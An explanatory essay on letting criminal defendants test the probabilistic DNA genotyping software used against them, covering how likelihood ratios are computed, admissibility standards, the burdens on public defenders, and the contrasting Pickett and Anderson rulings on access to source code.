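# Adversarial access: letting people test the software that decides against them

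## How DNA software produces its result and how courts test it

Adversarial access gives a person who contests a computer system's output the means to test that system. The person may be a defendant whom a program links to a crime scene, a claimant who has lost a benefit, or a rejected job applicant. An expert on that person's side usually does the testing. The idea comes from adversarial legal systems such as that of the United States, where opposing parties look for weaknesses in each other's evidence. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes defence lawyers as the only people in the American criminal system with a duty to probe the prosecution's evidence for flaws. If they cannot examine a program that produced some of that evidence, nobody else has a duty to do so.

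Such disputes are most fully documented for probabilistic genotyping software, which uses a statistical model to assess whether a person's DNA is in a sample. Three programs recur in the cases: TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics; STRmix, from government forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia; and the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner's office built for its own use. A speaker at the workshop on which the National Academies' *Probabilistic Genotyping* (2024) is based counted about 10 laboratories using the technique in 2016 and almost 90 in 2023.

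Should people have a right to test software that counts against them, and what has such testing achieved where courts allowed it? Most of the evidence comes from two decades of litigation over DNA programs. It is harder to say how far the answers apply to systems that learn their behaviour from data, or to decisions about benefits and jobs. The answers depend on what there is to test, so this section starts with how a DNA program calculates its result.

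### Why mixed samples are hard to read

A forensic laboratory examines about two dozen places in the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats a variable number of times. Each version of a locus is an allele, which analysts name by its number of repeats. Everyone inherits two alleles per locus, one from each parent, and the pair is the person's genotype there, for example 12,13. The laboratory copies these stretches millions of times, sorts the copies by length and plots them as a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height shows roughly how much of that DNA the sample contained. A good sample from one person produces one or two peaks at each locus, and a trained analyst can compare it with a suspect's profile by eye.

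A DNA mixture is a sample with DNA from more than one person. Everyone's peaks appear on the same chart, with no indication of whose they are. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) gives the simple example of three alleles at a locus, which could come from one person with two and another with only one showing, or from three people with one each.

*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes several difficulties that compound one another. Contributors often share alleles, so a single peak may represent DNA from two or three of them. If the sample contains only a few cells, the copying process picks up molecules at random, and an allele in the sample may not appear on the chart (drop-out). A stray allele from elsewhere may also appear (drop-in). Copying also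 creates by-products called stutter, usually one repeat shorter or longer than the real allele, and a stutter peak can look just like a true allele from someone who left very little DNA.

No one knows how many people contributed to the mixture, either. The traditional rule takes the locus with the most alleles, halves the count and rounds up, which gives only the minimum number of contributors. Because people share alleles, a mixture from four people can look like a mixture from three, especially if some of them are related.

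Before they had the software, American laboratories often reported a combined probability of inclusion, which is the chance that a random person would be included as a possible contributor to the mixture. The calculation gives every possible genotype equal weight. It also assumes that no allele has dropped out, and that assumption fails for the faint samples that modern methods can now detect. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Lemieux (2025) concluded that unaided analysts can do little with anything more complex than a simple two-person mixture.

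### From peaks to weighted genotypes

For each locus, the software considers the genotypes that the contributors might have had and gives each one a weight, rather than a yes-or-no judgement, according to how well it explains the peaks. Gill, Benschop and colleagues, who between them developed several of the programs, describe the history of these weights in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2021). Early "binary" methods treated a genotype as either possible or impossible, so its weight was 1 or 0. "Semi-continuous" models added probabilities of drop-out and drop-in but did not model peak heights. "Continuous" models, including STRmix and TrueAllele, also use peak heights.

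Peak heights help because they reflect how much DNA each person left. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a locus where one contributor has genotype 7,14, another has 10,12, and the first left twice as much DNA. The model then predicts two tall peaks at 7 and 14 and two peaks half as high at 10 and 12. If the measured peaks match, the model gives that combination of genotypes a high weight. It gives a low weight to a combination that pairs 7 with 10, because that combination predicts the wrong heights.

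There are too many combinations to try them all, so STRmix samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program proposes a set of genotypes along with other values, such as the amount of DNA from each person. It predicts the peaks these would produce, compares them with the measured ones, and accepts or rejects the proposal. Each new proposal starts from the last accepted one. An opening phase, the "burn-in", runs until the program has accepted 100,000 proposals, by which point it should have reached combinations that explain the data well. In the next phase, the program tallies the genotype sets it accepts and rescales the tallies at each locus into weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means that no other candidate explains the data. Because the process involves random steps, two runs on the same data can differ slightly.

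EuroForMix, an open-source program, instead searches for the single set of values that best fits the data. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that it models the scatter of peak heights with a gamma distribution, while STRmix uses a log-normal one. Each distribution is a modeling choice that could reasonably have been different.

### The likelihood ratio

To measure how strongly the evidence points to a suspect, which the weights alone cannot do, the program computes a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did.

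Take a sample from one person and look at a single locus. Let s be the suspect's genotype, w(g) the weight of a candidate genotype g, and p(g) the share of the population that has it. If the suspect left the DNA, the genotype behind the peaks must be s, and only w(s) matters. If a stranger left it, the genotype could be any of the candidates, and each weight counts in proportion to how common its genotype is. So:

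LR = w(s) / Σ w(g)p(g)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate genotypes, including the suspect's own. Gill and colleagues' general formula, for any number of contributors, also has a sum in the numerator. Kruijver, Kelly and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating DNA Mixtures with Contributors from Different Populations Using Probabilistic Genotyping* that the numerator's sum reduces to a single weight when there is one contributor and no stray alleles.

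In an invented example, the suspect's genotype has weight 0.8, and 1% of people share it. One rival genotype has weight 0.2, and 4% of people have it. The lower line of the formula is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.016, so the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.016, or 50. If the peaks had left no doubt about the genotype, the ratio would have been 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, so the doubt halved the strength of the evidence.

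Now suppose the police had arrested somebody with the rival genotype. That person's likelihood ratio would be 0.2 divided by 0.016, or 12.5, which still supports the claim that they contributed to the sample. If they did not contribute, this result is a false inclusion, which can happen even when the program has no fault.

A second contributor weakens the evidence further. Kruijver and colleagues give an example in which two people left alleles 11, 13 and 14 at a locus. Four combinations of genotypes could explain these alleles, with weights of 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. The suspect's genotype is 13,14. In a population where 6% of people have that genotype, a clean one-person sample would give a likelihood ratio of about 17, but the mixture gives 2.8. In another population, where the genotype is twice as common, the mixture gives 1.4, only slightly above the neutral value of 1.

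One locus therefore provides little evidence. Juries hear very large figures because programs treat the loci as independent and multiply their results together, as in the formula that *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* sets out for the program Kongoh. Three loci like the invented one give 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, and twenty give a number with 34 digits. In *Anderson*, a gun-possession case, TrueAllele reported a figure of 11.5 trillion.

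Multiplication also compounds errors. If a flaw in the model had shifted the two weights in the invented example from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2, the software would have reported a ratio of 50 at that locus when the correct ratio was 27. Repeated over twenty loci, this modest error inflates the total by a factor of about 180,000. Nobody could tell from the final figure, since the correct and inflated totals are both astronomically large. This is the best reason for wanting to examine how the software produced the number.

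### Why the ratio is not the probability of guilt

A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the data given one hypothesis with the probability of the same data given another. People easily misread it as comparing the probabilities of the hypotheses given the data. Butler and colleagues borrow a stock example to show the difference. An animal that is a cow almost certainly has four legs, but an animal with four legs is not almost certainly a cow. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, also made this mistake in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a leading decision on access to TrueAllele, when it explained the ratio as comparing "the probability that a given individual was a contributor" with the probability that somebody else was.

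Converting the ratio to a probability requires the odds that the suspect is the source before the DNA evidence is considered. If the ratio is 125,000 and the other evidence makes the suspect no more likely to be the source than any of a million other people, the odds start at 1 to 1,000,000. Multiplying them by 125,000 gives 1 to 8, so the suspect is probably not the source. If the other evidence had already narrowed the field to the suspect and a hundred others, the same DNA result would make the odds 1,250 to 1. On the verbal scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, a ratio of 125,000 counts as "strong support" in both cases.

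Even certainty about whose DNA was found would not establish whether that person committed the crime. A handshake can transfer a person's DNA to an object they never touched. Butler and colleagues point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce much the same ratio, though they may mean very different things in a case.

### What the analyst decides

The program does not work from the sample alone. Its designers chose the statistical model. The laboratory or the analyst then sets the height below which a peak counts as noise, removes certain artefacts, states how many people contributed, picks the population database and frames the two hypotheses. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example of how much the framing matters, with the same two loci and the same peaks throughout:

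| Assumption | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The victim's DNA is in the mixture | 4,143 |
| No such assumption, simple population model | 2,895 |
| A 1% correction for shared ancestry | 1,144 |
| The alternative source is the suspect's brother, not a stranger | 8 |

Each of these answers a different question, and none is a mistake. Which question the analyst asked matters to a defendant whose brother has not been tested. Butler and colleagues conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, so a result cannot be checked against a correct value.

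The spread between laboratories can be much wider. Gill and colleagues cite an exercise in which participants used a semi-continuous program, LRmix, on one mixture and reported ratios from 2,600 to 320 trillion. They attribute this mainly to human choices, such as the assumed rates of drop-out and drop-in, rather than to the software. That explanation is fair, but it comes from people who helped build LRmix, and it does little to help a defendant who sees only one of the ratios.

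A laboratory's own rules also affect the result. At the *Caneiro* hearing, defence counsel took the laboratory's analyst through a new comparison of one sample with a man she had excluded by eye in 2020. STRmix returned a ratio of 9,730 in favour of his having contributed. During a recess, the analyst worked out that the difference came from a change in the laboratory's rules rather than from STRmix. One locus had a placeholder for a possible missing allele, and the laboratory had since stopped excluding people on such loci.

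### In what sense these programs are AI

Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, calls his product the "TrueAllele AI system" in *DNA Matters*, his column in Forensic Magazine. The label is defensible if AI covers any program that draws inferences from uncertain data. But programs like this are statistical models in which people wrote the equations for stutter, drop-out and peak height. A reader with the source code can, in principle, check each equation against the published method. A learned model has no such list of rules to check, because its behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data.

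The distinction is not absolute. Laboratories calibrate STRmix with measurements from their own equipment. The Netherlands Forensic Institute also has tools that use machine learning to estimate the number of contributors. Gill and colleagues list lack of transparency among the drawbacks, because the tool gives a figure without showing how it was calculated. For now, though, the central calculation in these cases is one that people designed step by step.

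### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

Before a jury hears a likelihood ratio, the defence can ask for an admissibility hearing, at which a judge decides whether the method is reliable enough to use. American courts apply one of two main tests. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), which some states still follow, the method must be generally accepted in its field. Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers the expert's qualifications, the method's reliability and its relevance to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a flexible set of factors for assessing reliability: whether the method can be and has been tested, peer review, the error rate, the existence of standards, and general acceptance. Many states have adopted similar tests. New Jersey did so for criminal cases in 2023, which is why *Pickett*, decided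 earlier, applies *Frye* and *Caneiro* does not.

The party offering the evidence has to show only that the method is more likely than not reliable. Bove states that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, and leaves alleged flaws in the method or the result to cross-examination at trial. A hearing can still be extensive. In *Caneiro*, the judge heard twelve days of testimony and argument and received more than 180 exhibits before admitting the STRmix evidence.

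Abebe and colleagues identify two points besides the hearing when a defendant might need access. One is the trial, where the jury decides how much weight to give the number. The other is plea negotiations, when the defendant must decide whether to contest it at all. Anderson pleaded guilty after the judge admitted the TrueAllele result, so no jury weighed it.

### What a challenger might receive

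"Access" can mean anything from a user manual to the whole program. The kinds differ in what a tester can do with them.

| Material | What a tester can do with it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: published methods, requirements, design papers, validation reports | Compare the method with accepted science, and see which kinds of sample the developer and the laboratory tried | Whether the program does what the documents describe |
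| Fault records: bug reports and change logs | Find known faults and ask whether they affect the version in the case | Faults that nobody noticed or wrote down |
| The executable, the form of the program that runs | Rerun the case with other settings, and try new samples | Why an odd result occurred |
| Source code, the text that programmers write | Check whether the program carries out the stated model, and look for mistakes that only rare inputs trigger | How often the program errs, unless the tester can also run it |
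| Test data: DNA profiles from samples with known contributors | Count false inclusions and missed contributors | Performance on kinds of sample that the data lack |

Litigants ask for different combinations of materials. The defence in *Pickett* wanted the source code, the outside code libraries it relied on, and records of how Cybergenetics developed, deployed and maintained TrueAllele. The defence in *Anderson* received a description of the algorithm, a session on a computer running TrueAllele, the profiles from the case, about 27,000 other profiles and a log of changes to the code, but not the code itself. The appeals court held that this was enough.

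Most of the argument is about access to source code, though it is not clear that it should be. Abebe and colleagues object that a tester who reads the code without running the program learns little about its accuracy. Butler and colleagues emphasise data, saying that an expert needs validation results from known samples of similar complexity to judge the result in a particular case. But a tester who can only run the program may never try the rare input that triggers a fault, and might not recognise the fault if it appeared, since there is no true likelihood ratio to compare the output with. The code, the program and the validation data are most useful together, but defendants seldom get all three.

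## Why the affected person might be a useful tester, and what gets in the way

Code, a working program and validation data could go to someone other than the defendant, such as a government laboratory or an expert picked by the judge. The argument for giving them to the defence is that the defence will find faults others miss. Three claims support this: developers and prosecutors gain little from finding faults, the defence has a duty to look for them, and the defence knows what is unusual about its own case.

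Some scholars argue that access is a constitutional right, because the Sixth Amendment lets defendants confront the witnesses against them. *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) reports that courts have almost universally refused to extend that right to machine evidence. Supporters therefore depend more on showing that access does some good.

### Who gains from finding a fault

Forensic laboratories buy DNA software, but defendants are harmed when it wrongly points to them. In the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025), a brief that followed the testimony in *Caneiro*, the defence contrasts this with autopilot software. Pilots, passengers, engineers and shareholders all want the aircraft to stay in the air, while makers and buyers of DNA software have less reason to look for a mistake that harms somebody else. The defence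 argues that public ownership does not remove the problem. ESR, the New Zealand government institute that sells STRmix, has a board and revenue targets, and in its 2014 review it was counting on STRmix to help meet those targets.

Even a conscientious developer will miss mistakes. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2021), in *Seeking the Source*, compare programmers to writers who cannot proofread their own text. A programmer's coworkers often have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Testers check a program against its specification, the document that sets out what it should do, so they will not notice if the specification is wrong. Bellovin and colleagues cite a study in which 22 of 50 security flaws came from faulty requirements or specifications. An outsider who ignores the specification and asks whether the answer is right is more likely to catch such mistakes.

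The software's users do find faults, though. John Buckleton, a co-creator of STRmix, told the court in *Caneiro* that users had caught all 13 coding faults that its makers have published. The defence's software engineers were not reassured, because testing should catch faults before users meet them. They also doubted that users would notice a wrong likelihood ratio that looked plausible, such as 50,000 where the program should have given 10,000. The incentive argument is therefore weak for faults that produce absurd results but much stronger when the results are believable.

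A defendant might object to some design choices that are not faults. When an allele may have dropped out, STRmix uses a single catch-all allele instead of considering every allele it could have been, which saves computing time but loses some accuracy. To save time, its developers also loosened the threshold, from 1.1 to 1.2, on a statistic that shows whether the program's random search has settled down. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender complains that the developers made these choices with laboratories in mind and did not ask defence lawyers, judges or the public. It does not say that either choice was wrong. In *Machine Testimony*, the law professor Andrea Roth (2017) makes a similar point about the range of ratios that a program treats as inconclusive. Buckleton chose 0.001 to 1,000 for STRmix, and Roth thinks a programmer should not decide the range.

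### What the defence knows about its own case

A defendant needs to know how a program performs on the sample in their case, but a validation study reports how it performs across many samples. Abebe and colleagues imagine a DNA program that is right for 99% of mixtures and always wrong for the other 1%. The program would look excellent in a validation study, but a defendant whose sample belonged to the 1% would certainly get a wrong result. Abebe and colleagues propose letting the defence choose test samples that resemble the one in the case, and they develop this idea into a formal test.

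*Caneiro* gives an example of this knowledge. Some of the samples might have contained DNA from close relatives, who share many alleles. According to the defence, neither of the two laboratories involved had studied how relatedness affected STRmix when validating the program, a question a general reviewer might not have thought to ask.

The defence may also have a different account of who left the DNA. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. One complained that laboratories tested only the hypotheses that prosecutors gave them. The prosecution might propose that the defendant and two strangers contributed to a mixture, while the defence might want to include the defendant's sibling. In the previous section's textbook example, including a brother cut the ratio from thousands to 8. Roth likens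 trying other inputs on a program to asking a human expert a hypothetical question.

A defence lawyer can ask the laboratory to rerun the program, but that may reveal the defence's strategy. Several people told Jin and Salehi that their laboratories sided with prosecutors, and one said laboratories would notify the prosecution of such requests and seek its permission. This is a good reason to let defence lawyers run the program themselves, in private.

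None of this helps a lawyer who does not know that software was used. Some defenders had received DNA reports without recognising from the wording that the results came from a probabilistic program. One learned from an outside DNA expert that the local laboratory was adopting such a program. Several interviewees believed that police had hidden their use of facial recognition. An officer can include the person the software suggested in a set of photographs shown to a witness, and the court then hears only that the witness picked the defendant out.

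### Partisan experts

The defence has a duty to its client to look for faults, and an expert working for that client is not neutral. Abebe and colleagues compare defence testers to the hackers companies hire to break into their own systems. They concede that an overzealous tester could choose only inputs on which the program is bound to fail. The prosecution could then ask the judge to exclude the results as irrelevant, but Abebe and colleagues do not settle who should win that argument.

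American courts usually let each side's expert answer the other's rather than rely on a court-appointed neutral witness, and Bellovin and colleagues see no reason to treat software differently from other technical evidence. This reply works well when the question is whether a fault exists, because the finder's motives hardly matter if a second engineer can reproduce it. It works less well when the question is how much the fault matters, which a partisan expert may exaggerate. A defence expert also has no reason to volunteer a fault that made the likelihood ratio too low, so a collection of defence findings will be a one-sided guide to the program's accuracy. Company employees who testify for the prosecution have the opposite bias.

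### Independent verifiers and regulators

An outside team with enough time and money could examine a program more deeply than any defence expert. Software engineers call this kind of review independent verification and validation. Verification checks that the program meets its written requirements. Validation checks that it meets the needs of the people it affects. This is different from a laboratory's validation study, which tests the program on known DNA samples.

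The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender itself says that a defendant's review cannot replace verification and validation. That work can account for up to half the cost of building a program, which is more than the office could spend on a case. Two engineers reviewed the STRmix code for the office, under restrictions that prevented them from watching it run step by step. They found no glaring errors, and one, Paul Martin, called the overall quality of the code "quite good". The office argued that the review was necessary but not enough to establish that the software was reliable.

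The office's argument is sound, even though it had an obvious interest in playing down a review that had found so little. Bellovin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. A short review under restrictions is even weaker evidence that software has no bugs.

A review that finds nothing can even hurt later defendants. Nathaniel Adams, the other engineer, testified that people defend STRmix by saying experts have reviewed its code four or five times. Most of those reviews were his, and he thought the restrictions had made them ineffective. Court orders and the threat of lawsuits kept him from correcting the impression in public. He turned down paid work reviewing a newer version because he would "feel complicit" if he continued.

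Abebe and colleagues want neutral bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to examine forensic software, but doubt that these bodies are the right ones to stress-test it for a particular defendant. Part of the difficulty is that an independent verifier can examine a version of the program before laboratories use it, but cannot know which odd sample will turn up in a case three years later. Laboratories also change versions. The two laboratories in *Caneiro* used STRmix 2.5.11 and 2.8.0, and a clean report on one version would not show whether the other was reliable.

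Several proposals combine the two approaches. Roth suggests that states require software used in litigation to meet the industry's standards for design and testing, and that a public committee set rules for its key assumptions. Roth would also let the opposing party try the program before trial. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) lists both safeguards during development and access before trial among its five rights for the accused.

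Bellovin and colleagues would not require special access where the original inputs survive and the opposing party has everything needed to repeat the calculation. Special access would add little in such cases, because that party can redo the calculation and compare the results. By this standard, if the laboratory used the open-source program EuroForMix, the defendant should need only the case data and the settings, but a defendant facing a proprietary program could not check the result this way.

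### One defendant pays, many benefit

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault affects 1 case in 100 and a code review has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it. A defendant who pays for the review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining from it. But New York's FST was used in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017. At the same odds, the fault would affect 13 of them, and one review would help 1.3 people on average. For STRmix, which its makers say laboratories had used in over 220,000 cases, one review would help 220 people on average.

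So a review could be well worth its price to defendants as a group but not to any one of them, which is a common problem with public goods. The problem gets worse if confidentiality terms stop the reviewer from telling anyone else about the fault, because the other 219 people would gain nothing until somebody paid to find it again.

The work is also expensive. Bellovin and colleagues note that an audit needs specialised tools, may need a team, and often has to go to a specialist company. They accept that many defendants could not afford one. Public money may not be available either. The US Supreme Court has held that poor defendants facing the death penalty have a right to a psychiatric expert at the state's expense, but Abebe and colleagues say the law on other experts is ambiguous.

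In *State v. West*, a defendant who could not afford an expert asked Oregon to pay for one to analyse a breathalyser's source code. The state's Court of Appeals rejected the request in 2012, calling it a fishing expedition. West could say only that an expert might find something useful, and he probably could not have been more specific without the expert's help.

### What public defenders report

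The most direct evidence on capacity comes from Jin and Salehi, who interviewed 17 people between December 2022 and August 2023. Thirteen were public defenders. The others were a scientist, two technologists and a technology lawyer who had worked with defenders. Most interviews lasted about an hour and covered cases involving DNA software, facial recognition or gunshot detection. They recruited participants through a defence lawyers' mailing list and personal contacts, and did not interview judges, prosecutors, laboratory staff or developers. Only one participant had worked on cases in the Midwest. The study is good evidence of the kinds of obstacle defenders meet, but not of how common each one is.

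All the defenders said that an expert witness was crucial, because judges and jurors tended to trust the technology and struggled with the statistics. Experts were hard to find. Many people who understood the software worked for its makers or for the government, and the few independent ones were overworked because defenders across the country wanted them. In one defender's area, the court paid experts only at the end of a case, so the defender had to find people willing to wait for their money. Some lawyers never looked for an expert because they saw DNA in the file, assumed the prosecution had a strong case and turned to a plea.

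Defenders also have very little time. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanours or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. According to a 2019 report, individual defenders in New Orleans had at one time handled as many as 19,000 misdemeanours in a year, which left about seven minutes per client, too little time to question a DNA model.

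A later study, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), describes public defenders as systematically overworked and under-resourced. It examines how they might use AI themselves, not how they contest it. The defenders saw the most promise in using AI to transcribe and summarise large volumes of digital evidence, which might free some time for other work.

### Cases that end before the test

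Five of the people whom Jin and Salehi interviewed said that when a serious challenge came close, the prosecutor or the software company could withdraw the evidence, or the prosecutor could offer a better plea deal. The interviewees took these as attempts to avoid scrutiny. The study did not ask prosecutors, who might give other reasons, such as the cost of a long hearing or the strength of their remaining evidence.

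This is a success for the client. A defender who can get the DNA evidence dropped has to take the chance, even if it means never learning whether the software was faulty. Several interviewees had mixed feelings about this, because the next client would have to start again. The defence's duty to look for faults is narrower than the argument for access suggests, because it ends when looking no longer helps the client.

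Access may therefore help defendants in ways that don't appear in court decisions, since the prospect of a test can improve their bargaining position. The same pattern skews the sample of published cases. If prosecutors drop their weakest software evidence when someone is about to examine it, the evidence that reaches a ruling will be better than average.

### Sharing the cost

When a defender's office hires its own technical staff, they can use what they learn about a program in many clients' cases. Abebe and colleagues recommend that the government fund this and point to the Digital Forensics Unit of the Legal Aid Society in New York City, where technologists and lawyers work together. One defender told Jin and Salehi that the difference between having in-house experts and not was "night and day". But the people who praised the arrangement were mostly talking about well-funded offices.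 Elsewhere, a lawyer who happened to know some forensic science might help colleagues on top of a full caseload.

Sharing documents costs much less. New Jersey's public defenders can start from a past brief when a case falls outside their specialty, according to *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026). The office's filing in *Caneiro* runs to 194 pages, and a lawyer facing STRmix for the first time could save weeks by reading it. Abebe and colleagues suggest that academics write signed statements about a program's known weaknesses that any lawyer could file, and build shared testing tools with databases of DNA samples. The non-profit PDQuery already matches volunteer experts with public defenders. Shared testing tools are still of little use if the vendor will not let anyone run the program, and an argument that persuades a judge in one state may fail under another state's law.

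A court-appointed expert would deal with two of the obstacles, because they would not depend on the defendant's money or have a side to please. But the court would be relying on one person's judgement, which may have blind spots, and the defence would have to reveal its theory of the case to have the expert test it. A court-appointed expert therefore seems most useful for general questions about a program, such as whether the code carries out the published model. The defence still needs its own expert to examine whether the program works on a sample like the client's.

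The laboratories that choose these programs could also pay for the testing. If they insisted on independent verification before buying, every later defendant would benefit. Bellovin and colleagues suggest that early audits might not raise the total cost, because they could prevent some litigation. Unlike even the best-funded defender's office, an independent verifier would have no client to protect, so it could publish a fault whether or not a prosecutor had offered a defendant a good plea deal.

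## How courts decide whether a defendant may examine the software

Until laboratories insist on independent verification, a defendant who wants to test a DNA program usually has to ask a judge for access. Most American judges who have considered the question have refused to order access to TrueAllele's source code, although a New Jersey appeals court ordered it in 2021. The judges on each side were often answering different questions, because a defendant can raise the issue in two ways.

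### Two ways to ask for the code

Discovery is the exchange of evidence before trial. A defendant who asks for source code in discovery has to show that it matters to the defence, and has to make a stronger case if the developer says the code is a trade secret. The judge decides only whether the defence has a good enough reason to examine the code, not whether the program works.

In an admissibility challenge, the prosecution has to show that the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the result. If validation studies and expert testimony satisfy the judge without the code, the defendant does not get it, even if an expert might have found errors in it.

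Defendants do worse at obtaining the code through an admissibility challenge, even though the prosecution carries the burden, because the prosecution can meet that burden with other evidence.

Defendants often seek both to exclude the software's evidence and to examine its source code. In *State of Ohio vs. Maurice Shaw* (2014), the Cuyahoga County Court of Common Pleas dealt with a motion to exclude the TrueAllele evidence and a motion to compel the source code in a single order. In *Pickett*, the defence made its discovery request in the middle of an admissibility hearing, which helped it win.

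### *Pickett*: the code before cross-examination

One night in April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Conventional DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask. The samples from the guns and another from the mask were unsuitable for that analysis, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's software, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask, and did not link Ferrara to any of the samples.

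No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the State asked for a *Frye* hearing. Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of its development. The two sides negotiated for months but could not agree on the terms of an inspection, and in June 2020 the trial judge refused the request. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision in February 2021.

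The appeals court reasoned that more than one scientific field had to accept TrueAllele. DNA scientists might accept the statistical method, but computer scientists would also want to know whether the code carried it out correctly. The State offered 36 validation studies. According to the court, none examined the code, and Perlin had written or co-written six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals. Eighteen other courts had refused to let anyone evaluate the code independently, but they had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and these studies.

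The court also argued that a likelihood ratio can't be checked against a true value, the way a breath test can be checked against a blood test, so examining the code was the closest substitute. This goes a little too far, because tests on samples with known contributors can show how often a program implicates the wrong person, even if they can't show whether a particular ratio should have been a million or a billion. Reading the code wouldn't show the right size of the ratio either, unless the reader already accepted the model, but it would show whether the program follows the method its makers published.

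The court did not make access automatic. A defendant must show a "particularized need" for the material, and the judge should consider four factors:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the other side to try to produce the material, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the judge can protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order;
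4. any other relevant facts particular to the case.

Pickett met the first factor mainly through Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who later reviewed STRmix for the defence in *Caneiro*. Adams submitted a 24-page declaration explaining which materials a reviewer needs and why. The court contrasted this with *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), in which the defence wanted the algorithms behind BULLETTRAX, a device that makes three-dimensional images of bullets. In that case, the Appellate Division set aside a disclosure order as premature because nothing concrete in the record supported it.

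On the second factor, Pickett had asked for the version of the code used in his case and listed the accompanying documents. On the third, an Illinois court had already used a protective order to give the defence access to STRmix's code. On the fourth, the court in Pickett's case relied on the fact that there was no true value to check the result against.

None of the factors directly concerns how much the prosecution's case depends on the software. Pickett won access even though police had watched the shooting and conventional analysis had already linked him to the mask.

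The Appellate Division's reasoning is weakest where it draws on faults in other programs. Early in its opinion, the court stated that analysts discovered errors in STRmix after its makers had to reveal the code, but it later accepted that testing had found them first. Two weeks after the decision, the makers objected in STRmix (2021), *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett*, that several briefs supporting Pickett had misdescribed their program. The court's other example, New York's FST, supports its argument better, because reviewing that program's code was crucial to finding the errors.

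Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider because it had relied on incorrect information. The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, and the State sought leave to appeal on 22 March. That is the last entry for the case in *TrueAllele® Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of access rulings. The company's list of admissibility rulings, *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, has no New Jersey decision. Neither list shows that anyone inspected the code under the order or that a judge later admitted the result.

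### *Anderson*: reliable enough without the code

Pennsylvania police searching a bedroom found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID and two loaded magazines. Anderson, who was on parole, was in the room. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was in the mixture on the gun, so the police turned to Cybergenetics, whose software returned a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. DNA probably mattered more here than in *Pickett*, because the case depended on whether Anderson possessed the gun.

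Anderson asked the trial judge to exclude the result. After a two-day hearing with two defence experts, the judge admitted it. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal against the ruling, and in March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld it.

Writing for the court, Bove held that *Daubert* requires a method to be testable. TrueAllele meets that requirement because a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program includes the right ones. The defence could also have run its own tests, using the computer session and the 27,000 profiles that the government had offered along with the algorithm and the change log. The government had handed over test records for the part of the program that separates a mixture and the part that displays the ratio.

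Bove called the code "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that put into practice an algorithm the defence already had. This is the main disagreement with *Pickett*. The New Jersey court wanted to know whether the code followed the algorithm, and a copy of the algorithm does not show that. Bove thought it was enough that a challenger could run the program and look for wrong answers.

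Bove also declined to ask whether computer scientists accept TrueAllele, because the Third Circuit had defined the relevant field narrowly in earlier cases. Many sciences use software, and he saw no obvious limit to a rule that counted software engineers as part of the relevant field. That is a reasonable worry about *Pickett*'s approach. But most scientific software doesn't produce a number that a jury may treat as close to proof of identity, and a court could limit the rule to software that does.

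Some of the best evidence in *Anderson* concerned the defendant's own sample. Cybergenetics ran the DNA data through five programs from other developers, which all gave similar ratios. If a coding fault in TrueAllele had greatly inflated this result, its figure would probably have stood out. The comparison is less reassuring about assumptions that all six programs might share, and the company ran it itself. Bove also suggested that the defence could have compared the change log with the code of the other programs. That seems much less useful, since the programs use different models, so a difference between them need not be a mistake.

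The appeals court reviewed only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, whereas the New Jersey court examined the record and the scientific literature itself. Under *Anderson*, a federal judge may therefore admit TrueAllele evidence even if the defence has not been given the code. A judge can still order access in discovery, as a federal judge in Pennsylvania had done in *United States v. Ellis*.

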